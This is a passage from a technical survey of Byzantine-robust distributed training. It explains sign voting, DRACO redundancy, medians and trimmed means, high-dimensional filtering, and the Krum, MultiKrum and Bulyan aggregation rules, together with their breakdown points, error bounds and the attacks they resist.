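Bernstein and colleagues prove that training converges when fewer than half of the workers are "blind multiplicative adversaries". Such a worker computes an honest gradient estimate and may multiply each coordinate by any number chosen before it sees the estimate. It can reverse all its signs, randomise them or rescale its gradient, but it cannot look at the true gradient or coordinate with others to choose the wrong sign every time.

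The restriction matters because a blind attacker who reverses an honest estimate is sometimes right by accident. With 100 workers, 30 of them attackers, and p = 0.6, the honest workers send 42 correct signs on average. Blind attackers add another 12, and the total of 54 is usually enough for the vote to be right. Attackers who know the correct sign add none, which leaves the correct side short of a majority with 42 votes. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that cooperating attackers could control the vote.

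Even against blind attackers, the guarantee weakens as α approaches one half. The theorem bounds the average size of the gradient during training, and the part of the bound that comes from noise is proportional to

1/((1 − 2α)√n).

This part is twice as large when a quarter of the workers are Byzantine as when none are, five times as large at 40%, and 50 times as large at 49%. At 40%, keeping it unchanged would take 25 times as many workers. The theorem also requires every mini-batch to contain as many examples as there are rounds of training, which few real systems would do. Convergence here means only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen even when the model is poor.

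Bernstein and colleagues trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, using seven machines. The network still learned when three of the seven (43%) were attackers that reversed their gradient signs, although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the step size. On a smaller image task, they also compared the vote with MultiKrum, a rule that excludes outlying vectors. With seven workers, MultiKrum can be set to tolerate at most two attackers, and it failed completely with more, while the vote's performance declined more gradually. These experiments suggest that the vote tolerates faulty or crudely hostile machines well, but they did not test attackers who collude.

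### Sign votes against colluders

Mengoli and colleagues extend the proof to attackers who know the true gradient, see every honest report and act together. They argue that, because each attacker can send only a plus or a minus, the most damaging choice is always the opposite of the true sign. Convergence then requires α < 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest worker gets the sign right.

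This probability depends on how large the gradient is relative to its noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the gradient is one tenth of the noise's standard deviation, p is about 0.54 and the vote tolerates only 7% colluders. A mini-batch 100 times as large divides the noise by ten, which raises p to 0.84 and the limit to 41%.

Mengoli and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 27 workers. The attackers pooled their gradients, voted on the likely true signs and sent the opposite signs. With mini-batches of 64 examples, training failed once more than 33% of the workers were attackers. With 256 examples it failed at 48%, and with 512 it still succeeded at 48%. Mengoli and colleagues ran each setting only once and on an easy task, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

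The limit also tends to fall as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks while much of the noise remains. Bernstein and colleagues measured a run in which every coordinate's gradient was less than 1.2 times its noise by about the 40th pass through the data. Colluders can most easily reverse the coordinates with the weakest gradients. A wrong step there does less immediate harm, since the loss depends only slightly on those parameters, but it can stop the model from settling at a good solution.

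### DRACO: repeating the work so that honest reports match

Voting on whole gradients becomes possible if several workers compute the same gradient from the same data, because honest copies should then be identical. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, build a training system on this idea. In its simpler version, the server does the following:

1. It divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same data.
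2. Each worker computes the gradients for all of its group's data and sends their sum.
3. The server takes the majority vector within each group and adds up the winning vectors.

With 15 workers and f = 2, there are three groups of five. Even if both Byzantine workers are in the same group, its three honest members outvote them. The server recovers exactly the sum it would have received without an attack, so the final model is the same. This requires no assumption about the noise distribution, and any convergence proof for ordinary training still applies.

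Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that exact recovery needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average, however the workers encode their messages. With only 2f copies, f liars could tie with f honest workers, the same tie that sets the one-half limit. A second version of DRACO arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. The server then solves a system of equations to find the faulty workers. This version needs the same number of copies, but the number of workers no longer has to divide evenly into groups.

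DRACO has to compute every gradient 2f + 1 times. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, 100 workers need 21 copies of each gradient and 1,000 need 201. In both cases, the group does less useful computation than five machines without redundancy. In general, if a fraction α of the workers is Byzantine, the group does less than 1/(2α) machines' worth of useful computation, so adding workers barely helps if α stays the same. DRACO makes more sense when f is a small fixed number, such as two or three unreliable machines in a large cluster.

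Chen, Wang and colleagues measured these costs on 45 workers, five of them Byzantine. For the image network ResNet-152, computing gradients with DRACO took 20.8 seconds per round, up from 1.6 in ordinary training. The total time rose less steeply, from about 30 seconds to 68, because communication took much longer than computation in ordinary training. Training with the geometric median, the point whose summed distance to all reported vectors is smallest, took about 254 seconds per round, mostly because the server was slow to compute the median. That comparison depends heavily on the implementation and on hardware from 2018. The difference in accuracy is more informative, since DRACO reached 90% in a smaller image task with a single attacker among the 45 workers and the geometric median never did.

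The later paper *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) reduces the repetition to f + 1 copies by having the server compute a few gradients itself. At least one copy comes from an honest worker, so if all copies agree, they are correct. If two workers report different sums, the server requests the sum of half the terms from both and keeps halving until it finds one gradient on which they disagree. It then computes that gradient and identifies at least one of the two workers as faulty. For f = 5, DRACO needs eleven copies, while this method can use six copies and at most five server computations, or seven copies and at most two.

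*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (2019) adds redundant computation to signSGD and uses votes at two levels. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) gives up exact recovery and combines some redundancy with a trimmed mean. More redundancy made this method more resistant to attacks but gave each device more work. The paper leaves DRACO out of its plots of training loss because DRACO requires heavy computation.

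All of these methods need a server that can give the same data to several workers, which rules them out for ordinary federated learning. DRACO's vote also relies on honest machines producing exactly the same numbers, so rounding differences could split an honest majority.

### Ties, abstentions and many options

An attacker without enough votes to win outright may still be able to force a tie. If the server breaks ties with a coin toss, the attacker then wins half the time. If it uses a fixed order, such as alphabetical, the attacker can choose a false answer that comes before the correct one. The server can avoid both problems by returning no answer when votes tie or, in training, by leaving the parameter unchanged.

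Honest abstentions strengthen the colluders, who will always vote if it helps them. If a fraction s of the honest participants abstain and the rest agree, the right answer wins only when

α < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

When half of the honest participants abstain, the limit on colluders falls to one third of the group. With seven honest participants and three colluders, four honest abstentions produce a 3–3 tie. Adding participants does not always make the vote more reliable. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) studies voters who choose whether to vote and finds stable turnout patterns in which the better candidate has a constant chance of losing, however large the population.

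The threshold falls when honest participants split their votes among several acceptable answers. If they split evenly among k answers, each gets (n − f)/k votes, and colluders who agree on one bad answer win once their share α exceeds 1/(k + 1). With four acceptable answers, the limit falls from one half to one fifth. The same happens if the server counts different wordings of one answer separately.

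When only one answer is right, having many wrong options can help because honest participants' mistakes may be split among them. If 40% of honest participants choose the right answer and no wrong answer attracts more than 15%, the right answer leads by at least 25 percentage points, and the vote tolerates a Byzantine fraction of just under one fifth. With only two options, the right answer would lose at 40% honest accuracy even without an attacker. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) extends Condorcet's theorem to more than two candidates and to a large class of voting rules.

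The server can also require at least k participants to agree before it returns an answer. Setting k to f + 1 ensures that at least one honest participant gave the winning answer, though that participant may be mistaken. As with a quorum, k cannot exceed n − f. With ten participants and f = 3, k should therefore be between four and seven. In the 3–2–2 example, the false answer gets five votes, so the server would return no answer if k were six.

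Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, tested this kind of threshold on 50 copies of one language model, none of them malicious. On multiplication problems answered without written working, stricter thresholds raised the share of returned answers that were correct from 61% to 88%. They also proved that a stricter threshold can never increase the number of questions answered correctly. A stricter threshold makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than no answer and a person can handle the unanswered questions.

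### When to use a vote

Voting is the right choice when honest participants with the same input should give exactly the same output, as with a label, a yes-or-no judgement or a repeated calculation. Before using it, a designer should measure how honest participants split on the hardest questions that matter, because voting tolerates the fewest faulty participants on those questions. Voting on gradient signs suits training with limited bandwidth and large mini-batches. DRACO suits a cluster that has a few faulty machines and whose owner controls the data.

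Voting on raw measurements works badly because it treats close values as different answers. In the earlier example, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1,000 each appear twice among the ten readings, so a vote ends in a four-way tie that includes the false value. The median stays near the honest readings.

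## Medians and trimmed means over numbers and vectors

The median of numerical reports stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, but its error grows well before their share reaches one half. For vectors, the error also grows with the number of coordinates.

### Breakdown points of the mean, trimmed mean and median

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write the breakdown point as a formula. If X is a sample of n values and T(X) is the rule's result, it is

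ε*(T, X) = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(Y) − T(X)| = ∞ },

where the supremum (sup), or least upper bound, runs over every sample Y that differs from X in at most k values.

For the mean, this gives 1/n, because changing one value by c moves the result by c/n and c has no limit.

A trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest of n values and averages the remaining n − 2b. If an attacker controls at most b values, at most b lie above the honest range and at most b lie below it, so trimming removes them all and the result stays within the honest range. If the attacker sends b + 1 huge values, one survives the trimming and can move the average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore (b + 1)/n.

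In the earlier example, where two of the ten readings are 1,000, a trimmed mean with b = 2 gives 1.05. If a participant that sent 1.1 sends 1,000 instead, the result rises to about 167.5.

The median is the trimmed mean with the most trimming possible, which leaves one value when n is odd and two when n is even. In both cases b + 1 equals (n + 1)/2 rounded down, the count given earlier for the median.

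### Why one half is the upper limit

A rule that always returns zero never breaks down, but it is statistically useless, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. A limit on how many faulty reports a rule can tolerate is therefore meaningful only if the rule responds to its data. The usual condition is translation equivariance, which means that adding v to every report adds v to the result.

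No such rule can have a higher breakdown point than the median, because the earlier argument about two equal camps applies to every sample X. Suppose a large v is added to half of the reports, rounded up. A rule that tolerated that many corrupted reports would have to give a result near T(X) if those reports were the corrupted ones, and near T(X) + v if the others were. Because v is large, the result cannot be near both.

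Rousseeuw (2005), discussing Davies and Gather's paper, credits the upper bound for translation-equivariant rules to Donoho (1982). The argument also works for vectors because it uses only distances. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, examine how different equivariance conditions affect the breakdown points of rules for vectors.

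Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, considers rules that choose T to minimise the sum of a penalty ρ(xᵢ − T) over all reports. If ρ is symmetric and its slope is bounded and never decreases, any such rule has a breakdown point of one half. The median meets these conditions because its penalty, |x|, has a slope of −1 or 1. The mean uses x², whose slope has no bound, so one distant report can move the result arbitrarily far.

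### How large the error can be below the breakdown point

Loh describes Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction 1 − α of the data comes from the honest distribution and a fraction α from any other distribution. Suppose the honest reports follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker does most harm to the median by placing all the false reports far to one side. Half of all reports must still lie below the median t, and all of those are honest, so

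(1 − α) · Φ(t) = 1/2,

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The same attack is also the worst for a trimmed mean. Solving for t gives the following biases in a large group, measured in honest standard deviations.

| α | Median's worst bias | Trimmed mean's worst bias, trimming α from each end | Trimmed mean's efficiency with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
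| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 0.68 |

The median does not break down at 10% or 45% contamination, but its bias is more than nine times as large at 45%. Hampel's linear approximation to the bias, here about 1.25α, gives 0.13 at α = 0.1, which is close to the true value, but 0.56 at α = 0.45, which is less than half of it.

Adding participants does not reduce this bias if α stays the same. The median's random error is about 1.25/√n, which is 0.125 for 100 honest reports and 0.0125 for 10,000. The bias at α = 0.1 is 0.14 in both cases.

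No rule can guarantee a smaller bias than the median on normal data with an unknown centre. Suppose honest reports centre on −t in one group and on t in another. If the two distributions overlap enough, attackers in each group can add reports that make the combined distributions identical. Any rule then returns the same result for both groups and is wrong by at least t in one of them. The largest t for which a fraction α of attackers can do this satisfies the same equation as the median's bias.

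The trimmed mean has a larger worst-case bias than the median but makes better use of honest data. With 10% trimming at each end, its efficiency is 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the median. It is the better choice when attackers are rare and random error is the main concern.

### Two medians for vectors

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point y that minimises the total distance to the reports:

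‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

Suppose three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. If the third participant sends (0, 0, 1000) instead, the coordinate-wise median is still (0, 0, 0), the geometric median moves to about (0.50, 0.50, 0.41), and the mean's last coordinate rises to 333.

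Unless the geometric median coincides with a report, arrows of length 1 drawn from it towards each report sum to zero. A distant report therefore has the same weight as a nearby one in the same direction, which is why the geometric median moves so little. If we rotate all the vectors, the geometric median rotates with them, while the coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes.

Chen, Su and Xu give a bound that shows how well the geometric median survives. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the reports lie within distance r of some centre, the geometric median lies within

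2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) · r

of that centre. To see why, let R be the distance from the centre to the geometric median. Moving from the centre to the geometric median increases the distance to each honest report by at least R − 2r, and reduces the distance to each Byzantine report by at most R. The total distance cannot rise, since the geometric median minimises it, so (1 − α)(R − 2r) is at most αR. Rearranging gives the bound.

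The factor is 2.25 at α = 0.1, 3.5 at α = 0.3 and 11 at α = 0.45. It is finite for every α below one half and any number of coordinates d. But r usually grows with d, so the geometric median can be inaccurate in high dimensions even though the factor stays finite.

### Why the error grows with dimension

Suppose each honest report has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of the participants are Byzantine. If every Byzantine participant sends (1, 1, …, 1), each coordinate's median shifts by 0.14. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the total error is 0.14√d, or 14 when there are 10,000 coordinates.

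The geometric median does only slightly better. In high dimensions, the honest vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the attack and about √d from the centre. The unit vectors from the geometric median to the inputs must sum to zero, which gives an error of about 0.11√d, or 11 in the same example.

A filter that removes unusually long vectors would keep the false ones, because an honest vector's length is also close to √d, or 100 here. No single coordinate is suspicious either, since a value of 1 is only one standard deviation from the mean.

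Some growth in error with the dimension d is unavoidable, because even the average of n honest vectors has a random error of about √(d/n), which is 1 when both d and n are 10,000. More participants would reduce this random error, but not the error of 14 that the attackers cause through the coordinate-wise median.

### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

The attack becomes obvious along the diagonal from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1). Honest reports vary along it with a standard deviation of 1, while the false ones lie 100 away from the honest centre. The variance of all the reports in that direction is about 900, compared with 1 for the honest reports alone.

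Diakonikolas and colleagues developed filtering methods that search for such directions. A typical version works as follows:

1. The server computes the mean of the remaining reports and finds the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest reports could produce, the server returns the mean.
3. Otherwise, it removes or gives less weight to the reports that lie furthest from the mean in that direction, then starts again.

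Attackers who remain after this process cannot move the mean far. To shift it by s, a fraction α of attackers must on average lie s/α away from the honest mean. That alone adds at least (1 − α)s²/α to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows a variance of at most v, then

s ≤ √(αv/(1 − α)).

At α = 0.1 and v = 1, the shift is at most 0.33 in any dimension, compared with 14 for the coordinate-wise median in the example. For a single number, though, the median's worst shift is 0.14. Filtering avoids the factor of √d but makes the error proportional to √α, which is larger than α when few participants are Byzantine.

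The server also needs many honest reports and must know how much they vary. When there are far fewer participants than coordinates, honest noise alone makes the sample variance large in some directions. For 100 honest vectors with a million independent coordinates, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 10,000 times the true variance. The filter then has to tolerate far more variance, which attackers can exploit.

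*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves a guarantee for filtering in model training when at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine and extreme gradient values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) compares such high-dimensional rules with the geometric median of means, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Only the high-dimensional rules have the best possible dependence on d, but they take more than roughly linear time in the number of participants, unlike the other three.

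### Error rates in model training

Yin and colleagues (2018) study how accurately a server can train a model with either coordinate-wise rule. Each of n workers holds m examples from the same distribution. Training follows the rounds described earlier, except that each honest worker reuses its m examples in every round. The attackers are fully informed and may collude.

The formulas below give the order of the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones, omitting constants, logarithms and the dimension. They apply to a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum.

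- Coordinate-wise median: α/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m
- Coordinate-wise trimmed mean: α/√m + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is ordinary sampling error. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either. The two are equal when α is 1/√n, so with 100 workers, ten attackers add about as much error as sampling does. Adding workers reduces only the sampling error, while giving each worker more data reduces both.

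The median's extra term, 1/m, comes from skewness, the asymmetry of a distribution. For example, if honest data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, their median is about 0.69. Averages over m examples are more symmetric, but their median is still about 1/(3m) below the mean, and adding workers does not remove this difference. The extra term is harmless if each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers, but phones in a large federated system may not have that many.

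The trimmed mean avoids most of this bias but needs stronger assumptions. Its theorem requires the probability of extreme gradients to fall at least exponentially with their size, while the median's requires only bounded variance and skewness. Using the trimmed mean also requires knowing an upper limit on α, because it must trim at least a share α of the values from each end.

The median's theorem has a condition that rules out most modern models. One part of it is that

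α + √(d · log(1 + nmL̂D)/(n(1 − α)))

must be below one half, where L̂ measures how quickly gradients change and D is the width of the parameter space. Unless the logarithm is very small, this requires several times as many workers as parameters. A network with a million parameters would need millions of workers.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits. Byzantine workers replaced every label y with 9 − y and computed their gradients from the false labels, so their reports were wrong but moderate in size.

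| Model | Workers, with number Byzantine | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40, with 2 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10, with 1 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, although even the logistic regression, with 7,840 weights and only 40 workers, is far outside the conditions covered by the median's theorem. The attack was mild, since at most a tenth of the workers sent wrong gradients. The experiment also didn't test the robust rules without attackers, so the results don't separate how much of the network's remaining accuracy loss came from the attack and how much from the rules.

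The paper also tests a method that uses a single round of communication, in which each worker trains a complete model and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the parameters. With one of ten workers training on random labels, accuracy was 89.0% with the median and 83.7% with the mean. The proof for this method covers only quadratic losses.

The 2019 paper adds the dimension to the comparison. Its bounds on the error of the combined gradient, again omitting constants and logarithms, are as follows.

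| Rule | Attackers' influence | Sampling error | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | α√d/√m | d/√(nm) | √d/m |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | αd/√m | d/√(nm) | none |
| Filtering | √α/√m | √d/√(nm) | none |
| Lower limit for any rule | α/√m | √d/√(nm) | none |

The trimmed mean's factor of d may be larger than necessary, since its error in the normal example grows only with √d. No rule in the table reaches the lower limit for every α and d. The coordinate-wise rules do better when d is small and filtering when d is large.

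A small gradient error can still do lasting damage. The 2019 paper describes attacks near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Near that point the gradient is so small that attackers can cancel it and hold the model in place, even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper's remedy is to move the parameters by a random amount several times and check whether training then moves them away from the saddle point.

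### Averaging in groups before taking the median

The geometric median loses much of the benefit of having many honest reports. Chen, Su and Xu recover some of it by dividing the n workers into k fixed groups, averaging the gradients within each group and taking the geometric median of the k averages. Setting k = 1 gives the mean, and setting k = n gives the geometric median of the individual gradients.

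One Byzantine worker can ruin its group's average, so k must be greater than 2f. Suppose there are 100 workers, five of them Byzantine. If an honest gradient's typical error is 1, the average of a group of b honest gradients has a typical error of 1/√b. Multiplying this by the factor in the geometric median's bound gives:

| Groups | Largest share of bad groups | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
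| 100 groups of one | 5% | 2.1 |
| 50 groups of two | 10% | 1.6 |
| 20 groups of five | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 groups of ten | 50% | none |

Grouping improves the bound as long as not too many groups could contain an attacker. The 20 groups can tolerate at most nine Byzantine workers, compared with 49 for ungrouped reports.

Chen, Su and Xu prove that, with k slightly above 2f, the final error is of order √(df/N), where N = nm is the total number of examples. This is √f times the best possible error without attackers, so nine attackers triple the error. The result holds for strongly convex losses when each group has substantially more examples than the model has parameters. Different workers may be Byzantine in each round, as long as no more than f are Byzantine at once. The proof suggests a trade-off between accuracy and the number of attackers tolerated, but they note that this may come from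 their analysis rather than a real limit.

### Setting the trimming level when f is unknown

A trimmed mean discards f̂ values from each end, where f̂ is the assumed number of Byzantine participants. Attackers can move the result without limit if f̂ is below the true number f, and the rule discards honest information if f̂ is too high. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculate the effect of each mistake.

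They prove that if a rule has a finite robustness coefficient for f̂ attackers, its coefficient κ when there are only f attackers is at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose f̂ participants send 1 and the rest send 0. A rule designed for f̂ attackers must return 0, because the ones could all come from attackers, in which case every honest participant sent 0. But the participants who sent 1 may all be honest, with the f actual attackers among those who sent 0. The honest average is then p = f̂/(n − f) and the honest variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the squared error p² by this variance gives the formula.

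With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the minimum κ is 0.125 if the designer assumes ten attackers, 0.29 if the designer assumes 20, and 0.8 if the designer assumes 40. One rule comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum, so the formula describes how the error grows but not its exact size. Training for more rounds does not remove the error. Chen, Zhang and Huang construct cases in which the average squared gradient stays at or above the same fraction times G², where G² measures how much honest participants' gradients differ. The Byzantine participants in these cases behave exactly like honest ones, so the error remains even if no participant lies.

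The paper also reports an image-recognition experiment that used a trimmed mean with 16 participants. The Byzantine participants sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent; guessing would score 10%.

| f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
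| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With four attackers and similar data across participants, underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two. When honest participants held very different data, overestimating by three lowered accuracy by 11 points. These results favour a cautious upper limit on f, especially when the data are similar. However, the random-noise attack was crude, and a better one might do more damage even when f̂ is high enough.

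Past failure rates can help set f̂ for faulty hardware, as Chen, Su and Xu suggest, but they provide little information about a first deliberate attack. For attacks, the designer can count how many participants one person or organisation could control.

If the server picks a random subset of participants each round, f̂ must cover the round with the most Byzantine participants. Suppose 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server selects 20 participants. The average round has two Byzantine participants, but about 43 rounds in 1,000 have five or more, and a server that discards four values from each end would fail in those rounds. Discarding nine from each end, the maximum for 20 values, reduces the chance of even one failure in 1,000 rounds to about 0.7%.

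The coordinate-wise median needs no f̂, but it has the same accuracy as a trimmed mean with the highest possible f̂. With 16 participants, discarding seven values from each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. The bottom row of the accuracy table therefore also gives the median's accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise that does not require f̂. Their rule finds the point that minimises the total Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold T and in proportion to the distance beyond it. The server can compute this point by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the reports, with weight 1 for those within T of the current result and T/distance for the others. The rule gives the mean when T is very large and the geometric median when T is very small.

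Zhao and colleagues prove that when honest participants have equal amounts of similar data, the error caused by attackers is of order α√d/√(m(1 − 2α)), ignoring logarithms. The dependence on α is nearly optimal when α is small, but the error still grows with √d. A suitable T depends on how widely honest gradients vary, so the designer must estimate that spread instead of the number of attackers.

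## Choosing among updates by distance: Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan

Distance-based rules compare whole vectors, rather than treating each coordinate separately as coordinate-wise rules do, and favour vectors with many others nearby. Krum returns one of the reported vectors, and MultiKrum averages several. Bulyan adds a coordinate-wise step because an attacker can hide a large change to one coordinate from a rule that uses only distances.

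### Krum

The most obvious distance rule returns the reported vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can defeat it. One sends a vector so distant that it moves the mean of all the reports away from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean. Since the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule always selects the second colluder's vector.

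A safer method would examine every group of n − f vectors and keep the most compact. But 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, form about 17 trillion such groups. Krum gets a similar effect by ignoring each vector's most distant neighbours:

1. For each vector, the server computes the squared distance to every other vector.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, which gives the vector's score.
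3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the worker with the lowest number.

Suppose seven workers send vectors with two coordinates, and f is 2. Each score then counts three neighbours.

| Worker | Vector | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| C | (2, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
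| D | (1, 0) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| E | (2, 3) | 4, 5, 8 | 17 |
| P (Byzantine) | (48, 48) | 3,042, 4,141, 4,325 | 11,508 |
| Q (Byzantine) | (9, 9) | 85, 113, 128 | 326 |

Q is the mean of all seven vectors, so the simpler rule would return it. Krum returns A, which is close to the honest mean of (1.2, 1.2).

### Krum's two conditions

Krum's theorem requires n > 2f + 2. Each score counts n − f − 2 neighbours, so this condition makes the count greater than f and ensures that every score includes at least one honest vector. With only 2f + 1 participants, a score would count f − 1 neighbours. The f colluders could then all send the same vector, however far from the honest ones, and Krum would select it because its score would be zero.

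Krum can still select a Byzantine vector, but only if no honest vector has a lower score. Each honest vector's score omits f + 1 other vectors, at least one of which is honest. Any Byzantine vector included in the score must be at least as close as that omitted honest one. The distances between honest vectors therefore limit how far a selected Byzantine vector can be from them.

With ten participants, the condition allows three to be Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it could be relaxed. The version of Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* counts one more neighbour and needs only n > 2f, which allows four of the ten.

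The theorem's other condition concerns noise. If s is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient g, then η · s must be smaller than the length of g, where

η² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, η is 6, so the typical error s must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. For 100 workers with the same Byzantine share, η is about 36. Larger mini-batches reduce s, but the gradient also shrinks as training approaches a solution. The parameters are therefore only guaranteed to reach a region where the gradient's length is at most η · s. There, attackers can use the noise to bias which update is chosen.

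### The original experiments

In the published paper, Blanchard and colleagues first trained a small network to filter spam, using mini-batches of three examples. When 33% of the workers sent random vectors with a very large spread, averaging did not converge, while Krum did about as well as it had without attackers. Without attackers, averaging converged faster than Krum.

A second experiment used attackers who estimated the gradient from the whole dataset and sent a much longer vector in the opposite direction. With 45% of the workers attacking, models trained with Krum still learned to filter spam and recognise handwritten digits, and slightly larger mini-batches removed much of Krum's disadvantage after 500 rounds. Both attacks produce vectors far from the honest ones, the easiest kind for a distance rule to reject. The experiments show that Krum can tolerate large fractions of crude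 attackers, but they provide little evidence about attackers who stay close to the honest vectors.

### MultiKrum

Krum returns one worker's vector and discards the rest, so even without attackers its result is about as noisy as a single worker's estimate. MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the m vectors with the lowest ones. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and setting m = n gives the ordinary mean. In the example with seven workers, MultiKrum with m = 5 averages A to E and returns exactly (1.2, 1.2).

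Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed running Krum, removing the vector it selects, and repeating until m vectors had been chosen. This takes m times as much computation. They mentioned scoring the vectors only once as a faster alternative, but did not prove that it is resilient.

In *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) offered a proof for the version that needs less computation, with m up to n − f − 2. They also showed that, without attackers, its speed relative to averaging is of order m/n. With 100 workers and f = 10, m can be 88, so the slowdown should be small. Like Krum's theorem, the proof assumes that honest estimates are independent and come from one distribution, so it does not cover participants whose data follow different distributions. It concerns the direction of the result on average.

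### A large change in one coordinate

*Byzantine Machine Learning* credits El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with identifying a weakness of distance-based rules in 2018. The distance between two long vectors combines small differences across all their coordinates. An attacker can therefore submit an update that closely matches the honest ones on most coordinates but differs greatly on one, without being farther from them overall.

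Suppose honest vectors have a million independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest vectors are then about √2,000,000, or 1,414, apart. A single attacker sends the honest mean with 900 added to one coordinate. Its distance from each honest vector is about

√(1,000,000 + 900²) ≈ 1,345.

The false vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so Krum returns it. The attacker has moved the altered coordinate by 900, although honest values there rarely lie more than 4 from their mean. The attacker could move it by up to about 1,000 here, and this limit grows with √d, where d is the number of coordinates. MultiKrum only reduces the damage. If it averages the false vector with eight honest ones, the coordinate still moves by 100.

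Training may still converge under this attack, but to a poor model. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore distinguish weak resilience, which requires only that the gradient tends to zero, from strong resilience. The strong version requires each coordinate of the result to be, on average, within a distance of order 1/√d of an honest worker's value.

They argue that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. Finding the most harmful vector that a rule will accept could take about 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters. But the attack in the example needs only the average of the honest vectors, which an attacker who can see them could easily compute in about 10¹¹ operations.

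### Bulyan

Bulyan applies a distance rule first and then examines each coordinate separately. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe a version that builds on MultiKrum:

1. MultiKrum selects m vectors but does not average them.
2. The server computes the median of the selected vectors in each coordinate.
3. In each coordinate, it averages the m − 2f values closest to that median.

At most f of the selected vectors are Byzantine, so at least m − f are honest. If the server includes a false value among the m − 2f it averages, it must have left out at least f + 1 honest values, all at least as far from the median as the false one. In the example, the server could include the value of 900 only if two honest values were at least as far from the median.

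Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. As first published, it selects n − 2f vectors and then drops another 2f values in each coordinate, so the condition leaves at least three values to average. It tolerates one Byzantine participant out of ten and 24 out of 100, compared with 48 out of 100 for the original Krum. A group that expects 30% of its participants to be malicious cannot rely on Bulyan's guarantee.

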